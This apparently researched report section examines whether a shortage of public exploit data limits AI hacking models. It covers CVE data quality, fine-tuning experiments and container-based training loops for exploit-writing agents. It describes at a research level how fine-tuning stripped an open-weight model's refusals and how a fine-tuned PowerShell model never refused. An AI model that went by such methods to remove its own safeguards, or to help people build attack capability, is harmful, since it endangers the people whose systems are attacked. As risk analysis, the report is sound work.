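Errors in collections of vulnerable code can be worse. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) examined four widely used collections. In those drawn from real software, between 20% and 71% of the vulnerability labels were inaccurate. Between 17% and 99% of the entries were duplicates, depending on the collection. Some labels are wrong because researchers often treat all code changed in a security fix as vulnerable, although programmers often tidy up unrelated code at the same time. If duplicates appear in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by memorizing them.

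MITRE has also acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records have inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An old system causes the errors, and MITRE plans to retire it in 2027. Wrong dates do little harm to a model learning to write exploits, but they matter more to researchers who measure how quickly exploits follow disclosure, or who test a model only on vulnerabilities published after its training data ends.

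Some publicly posted exploits attack the person who runs them. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2022), in *How Security Professionals Are Being Attacked*, checked about 47,000 GitHub repositories that offered proofs of concept for vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2021. They looked for signs of this, such as code that contacts a known malicious address or unpacks a hidden program. The first version of the study classed 10.3% of the repositories as malicious. A revised version put the share at 1.9%, which shows how much such counts depend on the detection method.

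Neither figure includes exploits that are harmless but do not work, such as the fakes that circulated on React2Shell's first day. These are probably a bigger problem for training than proofs of concept that contain malware, because a plausible fake teaches the model something false. Malware does not harm a developer who trains on the text without running it.

The data is also uneven. Two of 126 weakness categories made up more than a third of the training examples that Chen and colleagues assembled from Exploit-DB. These were SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, and a broad category of memory errors. Both are old, well-understood types of mistake. Training data drawn from public exploits therefore includes many examples of these two but only a handful for most other categories.

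### How many vulnerabilities have exploits

Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, found public exploit code for only 4.1% of CVE records within a year of publication. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, found it for about 13% of some 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018. The second study used a wider range of sources and did not limit its count to the first year after publication.

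If those shares still held in March 2026, between 14,000 and 43,000 of the 337,000 records would have a public exploit. There are fewer vetted exploits. Rapid7 listed 4,000 when its database described more than 180,000 vulnerabilities, or about one exploit for every 45 vulnerabilities.

Attackers are known to use only a small share of vulnerabilities, and estimates of that share vary by source. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites 48,150 CVE records for 2025 from CVE.ICU, a site that tracks CVE statistics. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities that year, which would be 1.8% of that total. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities grew by 245, from 1,239 to 1,484, or about 0.5% of the total. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers counted an average of 10.5 newly exploited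 vulnerabilities a month, which over a year would be roughly 0.3%.

These are ratios rather than true shares, because some of the vulnerabilities attackers began using in 2025 were older. They also depend on what each organisation can see and how much evidence it requires. CISA, for example, lists a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence of attacks and clear advice on what to do about it. Still, all three counts imply that at least 98% of published vulnerabilities have no known attacks.

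For most CVE records, the public archives contain no example of anyone exploiting the flaw or trying to, so the number of records greatly overstates how much there is to learn from. The data is still not scarce, since Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on far fewer exploits than the archives hold.

### Growth and strain in 2025 and 2026

The number of records has grown rapidly since March 2026. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 for the year by 14 November, twice the total for 2025. The year's disclosures had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). If the March total was right, the catalogue now holds more than 400,000 records.

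Hardly anyone predicted this many CVE records. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 for all of 2026, but DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that the total had passed that figure by September. More than 31,000 further records appeared between then and mid-November, or over 400 a day.

Much of the increase comes from AI models searching old code. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes them as working through decades of neglected flaws in widely used software. Microsoft's monthly security updates covered about 100 vulnerabilities on average before June, but 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

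Known attacks have grown far more slowly than recorded vulnerabilities. Dontje reports that CVE records rose 105% in a year while known exploited vulnerabilities rose 37%, and that attackers had used only three of the 975 flaws fixed in Microsoft's September update. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities from January to 27 November 2026, 45% more than in the same period of 2025.

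Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the types of vulnerability that researchers discover as well as the pace of discovery. Woollacott reports that low-risk flaws have become less common among new discoveries, while flaws that allow remote code execution have become more common. High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, though they made up only about 3% of August's total.

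The organisations that maintain the records were struggling even before this surge. In April 2025, MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme was within a day of lapsing when CISA extended it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges* reports that NVD managers told a conference that same month that their backlog was growing rapidly, just as the team had recovered from a year of internal turmoil.

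CVE submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Its analysts added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but did not clear a backlog that had been building since early 2024. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add details to every record. It still lists them all, but its analysts now prioritise those with the greatest potential for widespread harm. They also no longer routinely score a record's severity when the organisation that submitted it has already done so. Harold Booth of NIST, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), said of the rising number of reports that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

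Officials are trying to improve the data. In August, NIST asked for public comments on how to modernise the NVD for AI-assisted research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, CISA published a framework for better CVE records, which Mascellino (2026) links to the rising volume of CVEs in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. If these efforts succeed, the data will be more useful to defenders and to anyone training a model.

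Volunteers who maintain open-source software face the same flood. Cornelißen describes how curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, changed its rules on 26 October. Its maintainers now accept reports of low and medium severity only in public, and keep the private channel for serious flaws. They hope more people will then help assess and fix the minor ones. As a side effect, descriptions of some flaws now become public before any fix exists, but only for those the maintainers consider minor.

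For the scarcity condition, the surge has added to a kind of data that was already abundant, but it has not added exploits or accounts of attacks at anything like the same rate. The average CVE record also has less expert detail than before, though Mosievskiy's $395 exercise suggests that a model can supply some of that detail cheaply.

### What is missing from the public data

Public exploit data lacks unreported zero-days, which intelligence agencies, criminals and companies that trade in exploits all have reasons to keep secret. Published counts include only those that somebody caught in use, and nobody knows how many others attackers used unnoticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group, for instance, notes that every zero-day in its 2025 data now has a patch, and that its numbers may change as investigators uncover past incidents. Woollacott reports that the group's average count rose from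 eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026.

AI companies may now also hold a large private stock of vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands, but according to Cornelißen, VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVE records to Anthropic by 9 November. Some of the rest are probably duplicates or flaws that developers fixed without requesting a CVE number, but many may still be unfixed.

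Public examples of complete exploit chains are also rare. Modern phones and web browsers isolate programs from one another, so an attacker who breaks into one part usually needs further exploits to escape from it and take over the device. The archives mostly hold exploits for single vulnerabilities, with little information on how to combine them. One exception is from 2019, when Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, published detailed analyses of five chains that attackers had used against iPhones. Apple had fixed the flaws by then.

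Prices give some idea of how scarce working chains are. In 2024 Crowdfense, which buys exploits and sells them to governments, offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. Buyers would not pay that much for something they could assemble from public parts.

Security companies also share some information privately. Dontje says Microsoft gives Talos and other partners advance guidance on detecting attacks on the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit, and sometimes a proof of concept. Like the PHP2Shell exploit that Trail of Bits kept to itself, this material does not reach the archives.

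The largest gap may be the lack of detailed records of real intrusions. A full record would show each command the intruder typed, how the network responded, which attempts failed and when the defenders noticed. Victims rarely publish such records, because the logs contain private information and releasing them could expose the victim to lawsuits or further attacks. Published reports usually summarise the successful steps, and ATT&CK condenses those summaries into general techniques.

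A few organisations have released logs from their own networks. In 2015 Los Alamos National Laboratory published 58 days of anonymised records covering more than 12,000 users and 17,000 computers. The records include the activity of a red team (staff or contractors who attack a network to test it). The data is useful for studying how to detect intruders, but the red team was not a real adversary, and the records show events such as logins, not the attackers' reasoning or what they typed.

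Data on proprietary and industrial systems is scarce for more practical reasons. Outsiders cannot read the source code of most commercial software, and the equipment that controls a power station or a chemical plant is expensive and often customised. Vendors and CISA publish advisories about such equipment, and Metasploit includes some scanners for it. These help people find a vulnerable controller on a network, but predicting how the attached machinery will respond to an attack is much harder and requires access to the plant or a realistic copy of it.

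The scarcity condition therefore does not hold for descriptions of known flaws, open-source fixes, single exploits for old vulnerabilities, or general accounts of attackers' methods. Public data of these kinds is plentiful, though noisy and often incomplete. The condition does hold for unreported zero-days, reliable chains against up-to-date devices, full records of intrusions, and detailed knowledge of closed or industrial systems.

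Like the functional data that biosecurity researchers want to guard, much of the scarce cyber data records what happened when someone tried something on a real system. But most of the functional data that worries Yassif does not exist yet, whereas much of the missing cyber data is already in company logs, brokers' collections and government agencies, and its owners keep it private for their own reasons.

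## What models gain from training on public exploit data

If a shortage of data were holding hacking models back, training them on plenty of exploit data should improve them a great deal. Researchers have trained small models on the kinds of data that are plentiful, including vulnerability records, archived exploits, practice puzzles and attack scripts. These models became good at sorting vulnerabilities and writing short commands on request, but they improved much less at building exploits.

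These experiments are weaker evidence of how much a model's abilities depend on the data than the filtering studies in biology. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, so Black and colleagues could start from a model that had not been trained on them. Open-weight language models have already been trained on much of the public web, presumably including copies of the exploit archives. A small gain from further training could mean that exploit data adds little to a model's abilities, or that the model had already learned most of what it could from such data.

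### A small model trained on archived exploits

In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues at Cisco fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. The model receives the public CVE number and description of a known vulnerability, the details added by the National Vulnerability Database, and any GitHub advisory. It then has to write a one-sentence attack summary and a proof-of-concept exploit.

To clean the exploits from Exploit-DB, the researchers kept text files that named a CVE number, and dropped very short files and exploits for vulnerabilities that affect only Windows. A program then discarded any file that lacked patterns typical of its kind of attack. A language model checked whether each remaining file was specific enough to support a proof of concept, and separated the code from the commentary. The remaining exploits covered 4,503 vulnerabilities, about 1.3% of all CVE records, and 126 of the 944 categories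 of weakness.

The researchers then had a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite the archived exploits, and told it to treat the originals as guidance rather than as correct answers. They report that this produced better training examples than either using the archived exploits unchanged or having Kimi write exploits without them. The public exploits therefore helped, although the researchers don't report by how much.

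Roughly four-fifths of the text that Qwen learned to write was Kimi's reasoning. An average example contained about 5,400 tokens of reasoning and 1,400 tokens of summary and code. Someone with only the public archives and no stronger model to rewrite them would probably have got a worse result.

For the test, experts picked 68 vulnerabilities that were not in the training set. Of these, 46 allowed remote code execution and 22 were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each model's exploit out of 26 by comparing it with a human-written one from Exploit-DB, and nobody ran the exploits.

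These are the average scores for remote code execution, with OpenAI's o3, the best of the 17 models tested, for comparison:

| Criterion | Maximum | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the right flaw in the right way | 5 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 2.99 |
| Runs the same way each time, without manual help | 5 | 1.04 | 1.76 | 3.31 |
| Avoids damage and side effects | 4 | 1.93 | 2.80 | 3.56 |
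| Checks and reports whether it worked | 4 | 1.31 | 1.47 | 2.79 |
| Follows a clear attack logic | 3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 2.28 |
| Has safeguards against unintended use | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Quality of the implementation | 2 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| Documentation | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Total | 26 | 6.58 | 9.38 | 16.96 |

Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning a small model on exploits for 4,503 vulnerabilities raised its score from 6.58 to 9.38. That is a 42.5% improvement, but from a low base, and it closed about 27% of the gap to o3. Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, scored 10.44 without fine-tuning, so choosing the larger model would have helped more than training the small one.

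Fine-tuning also helped most with things an attacker has little use for. It closed more than half of the gap to o3 on avoiding damage and nearly half on documentation, but only 12% on attacking the right flaw in the right way. The fine-tuned model averaged 1.03 out of 5 on that last criterion. A proof of concept earns one point just for using a generic method against the right type of vulnerability, so the average suggests that most of the model's exploits would have failed. Nearly a third of the total improvement came from harmlessness, which accounts for up to six of the 26 points and matters to a penetration tester but not to a criminal.

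Besides skill, the score also reflects whether a model agrees to answer and whether it completes a usable answer. An answer that contains no real exploit gets zero on every criterion except the one for checking success. GPT-5 had refused most such requests in the researchers' early tests, and it scored 4.10, below the untuned Qwen3-8B. Small models sometimes run out of space before they reach the code, or repeat themselves until the answer is useless. Some of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from finishing its answers more often rather than from knowing more about exploits.

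Fine-tuning made the model worse at path traversal. Its total fell from 13.53 to 10.18, and its score for attacking the right flaw fell from 2.06 to 1.46. Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal attacks follow simple patterns that a model can memorise, whereas remote code execution often requires reasoning through several steps, which the training examples emphasised. They also noticed that badly configured training runs, in which the model memorised its examples, had the opposite effect, making the model better at path traversal and worse at remote code execution.

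This explanation is plausible, but the scores are too noisy to confirm it. The untuned Qwen3-8B beat the larger Qwen3-14B on both types of flaw, by almost four points on path traversal, which is hard to explain if the score measures skill alone. The test included only 22 path traversal cases, and a single language model did the scoring. The researchers acknowledge that such judges can be biased and inconsistent, and recommend running exploits in isolated environments as the main test of whether they work.

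Putting public data in the prompt also helped. All 17 models wrote better exploits when the researchers included more information about the vulnerability. The largest gain came from adding the National Vulnerability Database's details to the CVE number and description, and further material helped less. A model that can look up a vulnerability's record when needed may gain little from training on thousands of others.

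### One method applied to biology and hacking

Chen and colleagues used a small model and one rented machine, so a better-funded attacker might get much more from the same kind of data. OpenAI tested this in August 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

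For biology, gpt-oss trained on questions from public benchmarks and from OpenAI's internal collections, including one on the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. It also trained to find mistakes that o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols from the internet. It could use a web browser throughout. On a separate set of examples, it was rewarded for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. Fine-tuning can generally remove an open-weight model's refusals this way on any subject.

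Retraining substantially improved the model's scores on many biology tests. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training on that task. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models had about the same average score.

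Wallace and colleagues also examined the effect of training a model on less biology data. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's original training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests. After the researchers removed o4-mini's refusals as well, the two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no visible effect.

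This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering removed specialised knowledge, because they deleted every document their filter flagged, whereas a half-sized dataset still covers most of the same facts. The comparison is rough, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in many other ways, but it suggests that partial restrictions on biology text achieve very little. The researchers add that restoring the missing half might not quickly help an attacker either.

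For hacking, the training set was 264 capture-the-flag tasks from public competitions. They covered cryptography, web applications, forensics and several other areas. Some were at high school level, some were at college level, and some had no rating. The model worked in a command-line environment with standard penetration testing tools, and could browse the web except for sites that might contain the solutions. The training used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rather than archived exploits, and this method can also produce new training data.

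The researchers held back the professional-level tasks for the final test. Training raised the score on these by less than the margin of error. On every hacking test, o3 matched or beat all versions of gpt-oss. The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, four rated easy and one medium. In the medium one, the model had to break into an online shop and move between several of its machines. Without hints, every model, including o3, failed all five.

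Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by an early version of o3 and, in a separate experiment, had it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

They also estimated how far repetition alone could take the model, using a version of the formula for repeated tries that allows for overlap between them:

success rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

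Here *p* is the chance of success on one try, *k* is the number of tries, and *α* measures how much each extra try adds. With *α* = 1 this is the formula for independent tries, and with a smaller *α* the benefit of repetition fades sooner. From a fit to the test results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks. They note that this might be practical for someone who searches open-source code in private. An intruder on a live network would probably attract attention long before the 367th try.

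Most of gpt-oss's mistakes had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, ignored hints, gave up on promising approaches, and sometimes guessed the answer instead of continuing. Browsing helped little, because the model did not try it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lacked general skill at long tasks, and that a few hundred hacking puzzles could not add much because it had already practised such tasks extensively before release.

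Biology scores rose far more than hacking scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing biology tasks and made better use of the browser. Neither change could help with hacking, since gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks and rarely found anything useful online. The researchers also describe the hacking data as small and strong on cryptography, but with no examples of real zero-days. The study therefore does not show that biology depends on specialised data and hacking does not.

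Frontier models have since become far better at hacking. OpenAI rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In September 2026 the company announced that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the next level up, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems without help. The comparison with o3 is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a retrained open-weight model would be today. The failure analysis remains more useful because it identified weaknesses that developers could fix through general training, without more exploit data.

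### Sorting, searching and writing short scripts

Small specialized models do much better on narrower tasks. Mosievskiy trained one to read a CVE description and name the type of weakness, using 234,770 descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had labelled. The model is based on RoBERTa, an older language model, and has 125 million parameters. Training took about four hours on one consumer graphics card.

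On an outside benchmark of 1,000 vulnerabilities, the small model chose exactly the right category 75.6% of the time. A Cisco security model 64 times its size scored 75.3%, a statistical tie, and GPT-4 scored 72.0%. Google's closed security models did better, at roughly 85%. The small model's true accuracy may be higher, because many of its answers marked wrong named a more specific version of the official category. When Mosievskiy counted those as correct, its accuracy rose to 86.5%.

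Training on security text helps with this task. Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on cybersecurity text. It scored 72.0% on the same benchmark, while an ordinary Llama model of that size, from a slightly earlier version, scored 44.7%. None of the exploit-writing experiments produced a gain that large.

The task suits small models because a vulnerability's description often makes its category obvious. On Mosievskiy's own test set, which excluded vulnerabilities with disputed labels, a simple statistical program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's main advantage was in rarer categories, though it was still unreliable on those with only a handful of examples. More public data directly helps models learn this sort of skill, but identifying a flaw as an SQL injection takes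 much less skill than exploiting it.

Finding a flaw in source code is harder. *Antares-350M*, Cisco's page for a model with 350 million parameters, reports results on a benchmark in which models identify the vulnerable files in a software project. The model beat several much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, but its F1 score was only 0.135. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right files and names few wrong ones, so Antares and the models it beat all scored poorly. Antares completed all 500 tasks in about 11 minutes on a single processor. Cisco later reported that, on two benchmarks built by other people, the Antares models matched online agents that cost far more to run.

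RedShell is closer to attack work. In *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models*, Bessa, Claro and colleagues (2026) set out to help penetration testers write PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows that administrators and intruders both use. They started with 1,127 malicious commands that earlier researchers had collected from public wikis, blogs and attack tools, each paired with an English description, and added 1,135 more. Then they fine-tuned three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the original collection took 28 to 47 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

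At least 90% of the resulting commands were valid PowerShell. By several measures of textual similarity, they were closer to the reference answers than the output of GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and earlier specialist models, two of which had first trained on nearly 90,000 ordinary PowerShell samples. But similarity is a poor test of whether code works, and a model trained on commands from the same collection as the reference answers can more easily match their style. Bessa and colleagues also didn't compare their fine-tuned models with the original versions, so it is unclear how much the models learned from the malicious data.

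The researchers therefore also ran some of the commands. They built a small test network and divided an attack on it into ten stages. At each stage, a person told the model what to do, and the researchers judged whether the resulting command achieved it. RedShell and ChatGPT both did well. RedShell also followed standard attack practice at every stage and, unlike ChatGPT, never refused, but it used some outdated addresses and settings.

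This is a useful result for a model that runs on a gaming computer, but it measures translation from English into PowerShell. The test left out most of the difficult work of an intrusion. The researchers chose the targets, knew the vulnerabilities in advance and planned the attack themselves, and they assumed that the attacker had already broken into the network.

### Specialists built on larger models

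In October 2026 the security company Cantina released apex-flash-1, a large specialist model with open weights. It has 321 billion parameters and uses about 18 billion at a time. Cantina made it by applying reinforcement learning to GLM-5.3-Flash, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026), Cantina built the training set from only 50 real vulnerabilities. Each appeared in three versions, which differed in how much guidance the model received and whether it could see the source code.

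The vulnerabilities Cantina chose differ greatly from those in Exploit-DB. In 72% of cases, the software failed to check permissions properly. Another 18% involved errors in accounting or numerical precision. Such flaws depend on what a particular program is meant to do, so a model can't find them just by recognising familiar code patterns.

Cantina tested the model on 60 tasks made from 20 other vulnerabilities:

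| Model | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, before the extra training | 36 | $4.56 |
| apex-flash-1 | 40 | $2.38 |
| Claude Opus 5, a closed general-purpose model | 43 | $74.68 |

The company reported these figures from its own benchmark, with one run per model. The difference of four tasks is weak evidence that training helped at all. If the two versions were equally good and their results differed on only four tasks, all four would still favour the same version one time in eight. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests, because the 60 tasks are variations on 20 vulnerabilities and are not independent.

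The fall in cost is more striking. The trained model solved at least as many tasks for about half the money, so it may have learned to solve them with less wasted effort. That would suit its intended role, since Cantina presents apex-flash-1 as a worker for a larger model to direct.

GLM-5.3-Flash solved 60% of the tasks before Cantina's training, which added at most a few percentage points. In the Cisco and OpenAI results, the choice of base model also mattered more than the specialised data. Because the base model was already so capable, apex-flash-1 is a poor example of how much a model can gain from training on 50 vulnerabilities. A much weaker base model might have gained more, or nothing.

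Google and Microsoft report better results from specialised models. Google DeepMind (2026) describes 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its Gemini 3.5 Flash model for security work. In two hours, the model found several vulnerabilities in real services, including a memory-corruption flaw in a sensitive system. It then wrote a fully reliable exploit that got past two standard protections. Security testers at Google and at the cloud security company Wiz considered it significantly better than the ordinary 3.5 Flash. If they are right, specialisation can improve exploit building by more than Cisco's and OpenAI's experiments suggest.

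Google DeepMind and Microsoft have data that outsiders would struggle to match. Google DeepMind points to OSV.dev, its public database of over 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities, and to more than ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software for crashes. Microsoft partly credits "uniquely rich historical training data" for its MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, SecurityWeek reports. Private data of this kind could explain why their specialist models seem to have gained more than models trained on public archives.

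It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the data. Microsoft says its system beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Google's specialist model at finding vulnerabilities in CyberGym, but that system combined Microsoft's own specialist with its MDASH software and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. Microsoft designed its specialist to handle up to 90% of tasks and pass the hardest to GPT-5.4. The system costs half as much as Microsoft's previous best, which is good evidence that specialists save money on routine work but much weaker evidence that they can do the hardest work themselves.

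Developers without a private archive can try to create the data they lack. *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes producing synthetic cybersecurity data on a large scale and using it as the foundation for a specialized model, which also underwent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If models can learn from synthetic data what they can't learn from public archives, a shortage of real examples matters much less.

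## Making training data by running code

Synthetic data is often wrong, and a model that trains on wrong examples learns the mistakes. Mistakes in exploits are fairly easy to catch because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Someone with a copy of a vulnerable program can have a model attack it thousands of times, check every attempt automatically, and train on the ones that worked. Nobody has to publish an exploit first. The data-scarcity argument depends on substitutes for scarce data being expensive, which isn't true in cyber if this method is cheap.

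### The attempt-and-check loop

A developer takes an old version of a program with a known flaw and rebuilds it in a container, a package that holds the program and everything it needs to run, sealed off from the rest of the computer. Containers start quickly and take few resources to copy, so thousands of attempts can run side by side without disturbing each other. If an attempt breaks the program, the developer deletes the container and opens a fresh one.

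In each container, the model gets a task, such as making the program crash in a particular way, and works on it through a harness. A separate checker then verifies the result. Developers can fine-tune a model on records of successful attempts, which may come from a stronger model. They can also train the model with reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task. Write *R*ᵢ for the reward for attempt *i*, which is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *R̄* for the average reward of the group. Then

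*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *R̄*

Training makes the choices in attempt *i* more likely if *A*ᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on language models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training with groups of 16 attempts. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its *A* is 15/16 and each failure's is −1/16, so the rare success strongly influences the model.

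### Checking against the fix

The loop needs a reliable check. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used one for its benchmark of 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model receives a short description of a flaw and the source code from just before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Each program includes sanitizers, which are extra checks that crash the program when it misuses memory. An input passes if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one. Large programs can crash in many ways, so running the fixed version helps confirm that the input triggered the right flaw.

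Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports. Checking an attempt takes two runs of a program. Even inputs that fail the check can be useful to an attacker. Some of the models' inputs also crashed the fixed versions of the programs, which led the researchers to 17 incomplete fixes and 10 zero-days.

The flaws came from Google's OSS-Fuzz, which feeds programs random inputs and saves the ones that cause crashes. But a saved input is useful only to someone who can still build the old version of the program, and old versions stop building as the software they depend on changes or disappears. In *ARVO*, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of the old versions they tried in a comparison of methods no longer built with the standard tools.

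Their own system, ARVO, automates the repairs. It rebuilt 6,138 flaws from 311 projects, 81% of the flaws it attempted. For each one, it supplies a container with the flaw and another with the fix, and anyone can start either one with a single command. An earlier version of the collection supplied 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws.

CyberGym's check sometimes gives the wrong result. Xiaomi points out that if the original fix was incomplete, a correct input still crashes the fixed version and fails the check. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. These errors matter more in training than in testing because the model learns from them. Xiaomi instead compares each crash with the original crash report and accepts an input only if it causes the same type of error at the same place in the code. This check gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute.

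### Building practice targets

One objection is that the labour has only moved from writing exploits to building environments. Building them was a serious obstacle when people did it themselves. In Mu and colleagues' 2018 study, security analysts spent an average of nearly ten hours reproducing each Linux flaw.

Language models now do much of this work. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, gave cooperating models 841 CVE records from 2024 and 2025. The models rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced a verified exploit for 428 of the CVEs, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, report that a similar system took an average of 48 minutes per flaw, compared with 5 to 24 hours for an expert. On 454 recent CVEs, 66.2% of its results passed a manual check.

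These success rates apply to favourable cases, because Luo and colleagues selected CVEs that looked reproducible and avoided those that needed proprietary software or special hardware. The method therefore does little about the shortage of data on industrial equipment and closed systems. Even for open-source software, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which extends the benchmark to finding and repairing flaws, describes preparing good tests at scale as a significant challenge. One difficulty is that the software that runs AI agents typically needs newer system libraries than many old programs came with.

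Developers can also create flaws instead of waiting for someone to disclose them. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) had language models make small changes to real C and C++ projects, such as weakening a check on the size of an input. They kept a change only if the project still passed its ordinary tests and a generated attack worked on the altered version but not on the original. This produced 1,034 flaws in 80 projects.

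Lbath and colleagues call the availability of training data the binding constraint on better security agents. The data they mean is vulnerable software that runs and comes with a check, and their method makes it from public code, so their claim supports the data-scarcity argument less than it seems to.

### What the trained models gained

Capture-the-flag puzzles are the easiest tasks to prepare. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues packaged 658 of them in containers. They had two large open-weight models attempt the puzzles, then fine-tuned smaller models on 486 of the successful attempts. The largest of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of the puzzles in three other sets, up from 22.0% before fine-tuning.

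Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a model with only four billion parameters for one step of an intrusion, gaining full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account. A program generated practice machines with varied passwords, file names and configuration mistakes, and the researchers kept the details of the test machines out of the training data. Fine-tuning on 2,000 successful attempts by a stronger model raised the success rate on the test machines from 40.8% to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together cost about $121 in computing.

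The main results are:

| Work | Training material | Model size (parameters) | Held-out test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | 486 successful attempts | 8 billion | Practice puzzles | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | The same | 32 billion | Practice puzzles | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Normann and colleagues | 2,000 successful attempts, then reinforcement learning | 4 billion | Taking full control of a Linux machine | 40.8% | 93.3% |
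| Xiaomi | Examples from a larger model, then reinforcement learning on about 1,000 tasks | 9 billion | Triggering known flaws | 5.7% | 47.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | Attempts in over 1,000 rebuilt environments | 32 billion | Repairing flaws | 5.3% | 35.8% |
| Lbath and colleagues, *CyberForge* | Successful repairs of inserted flaws | 31 billion | Repairing flaws | 58.0% | 72.7% |

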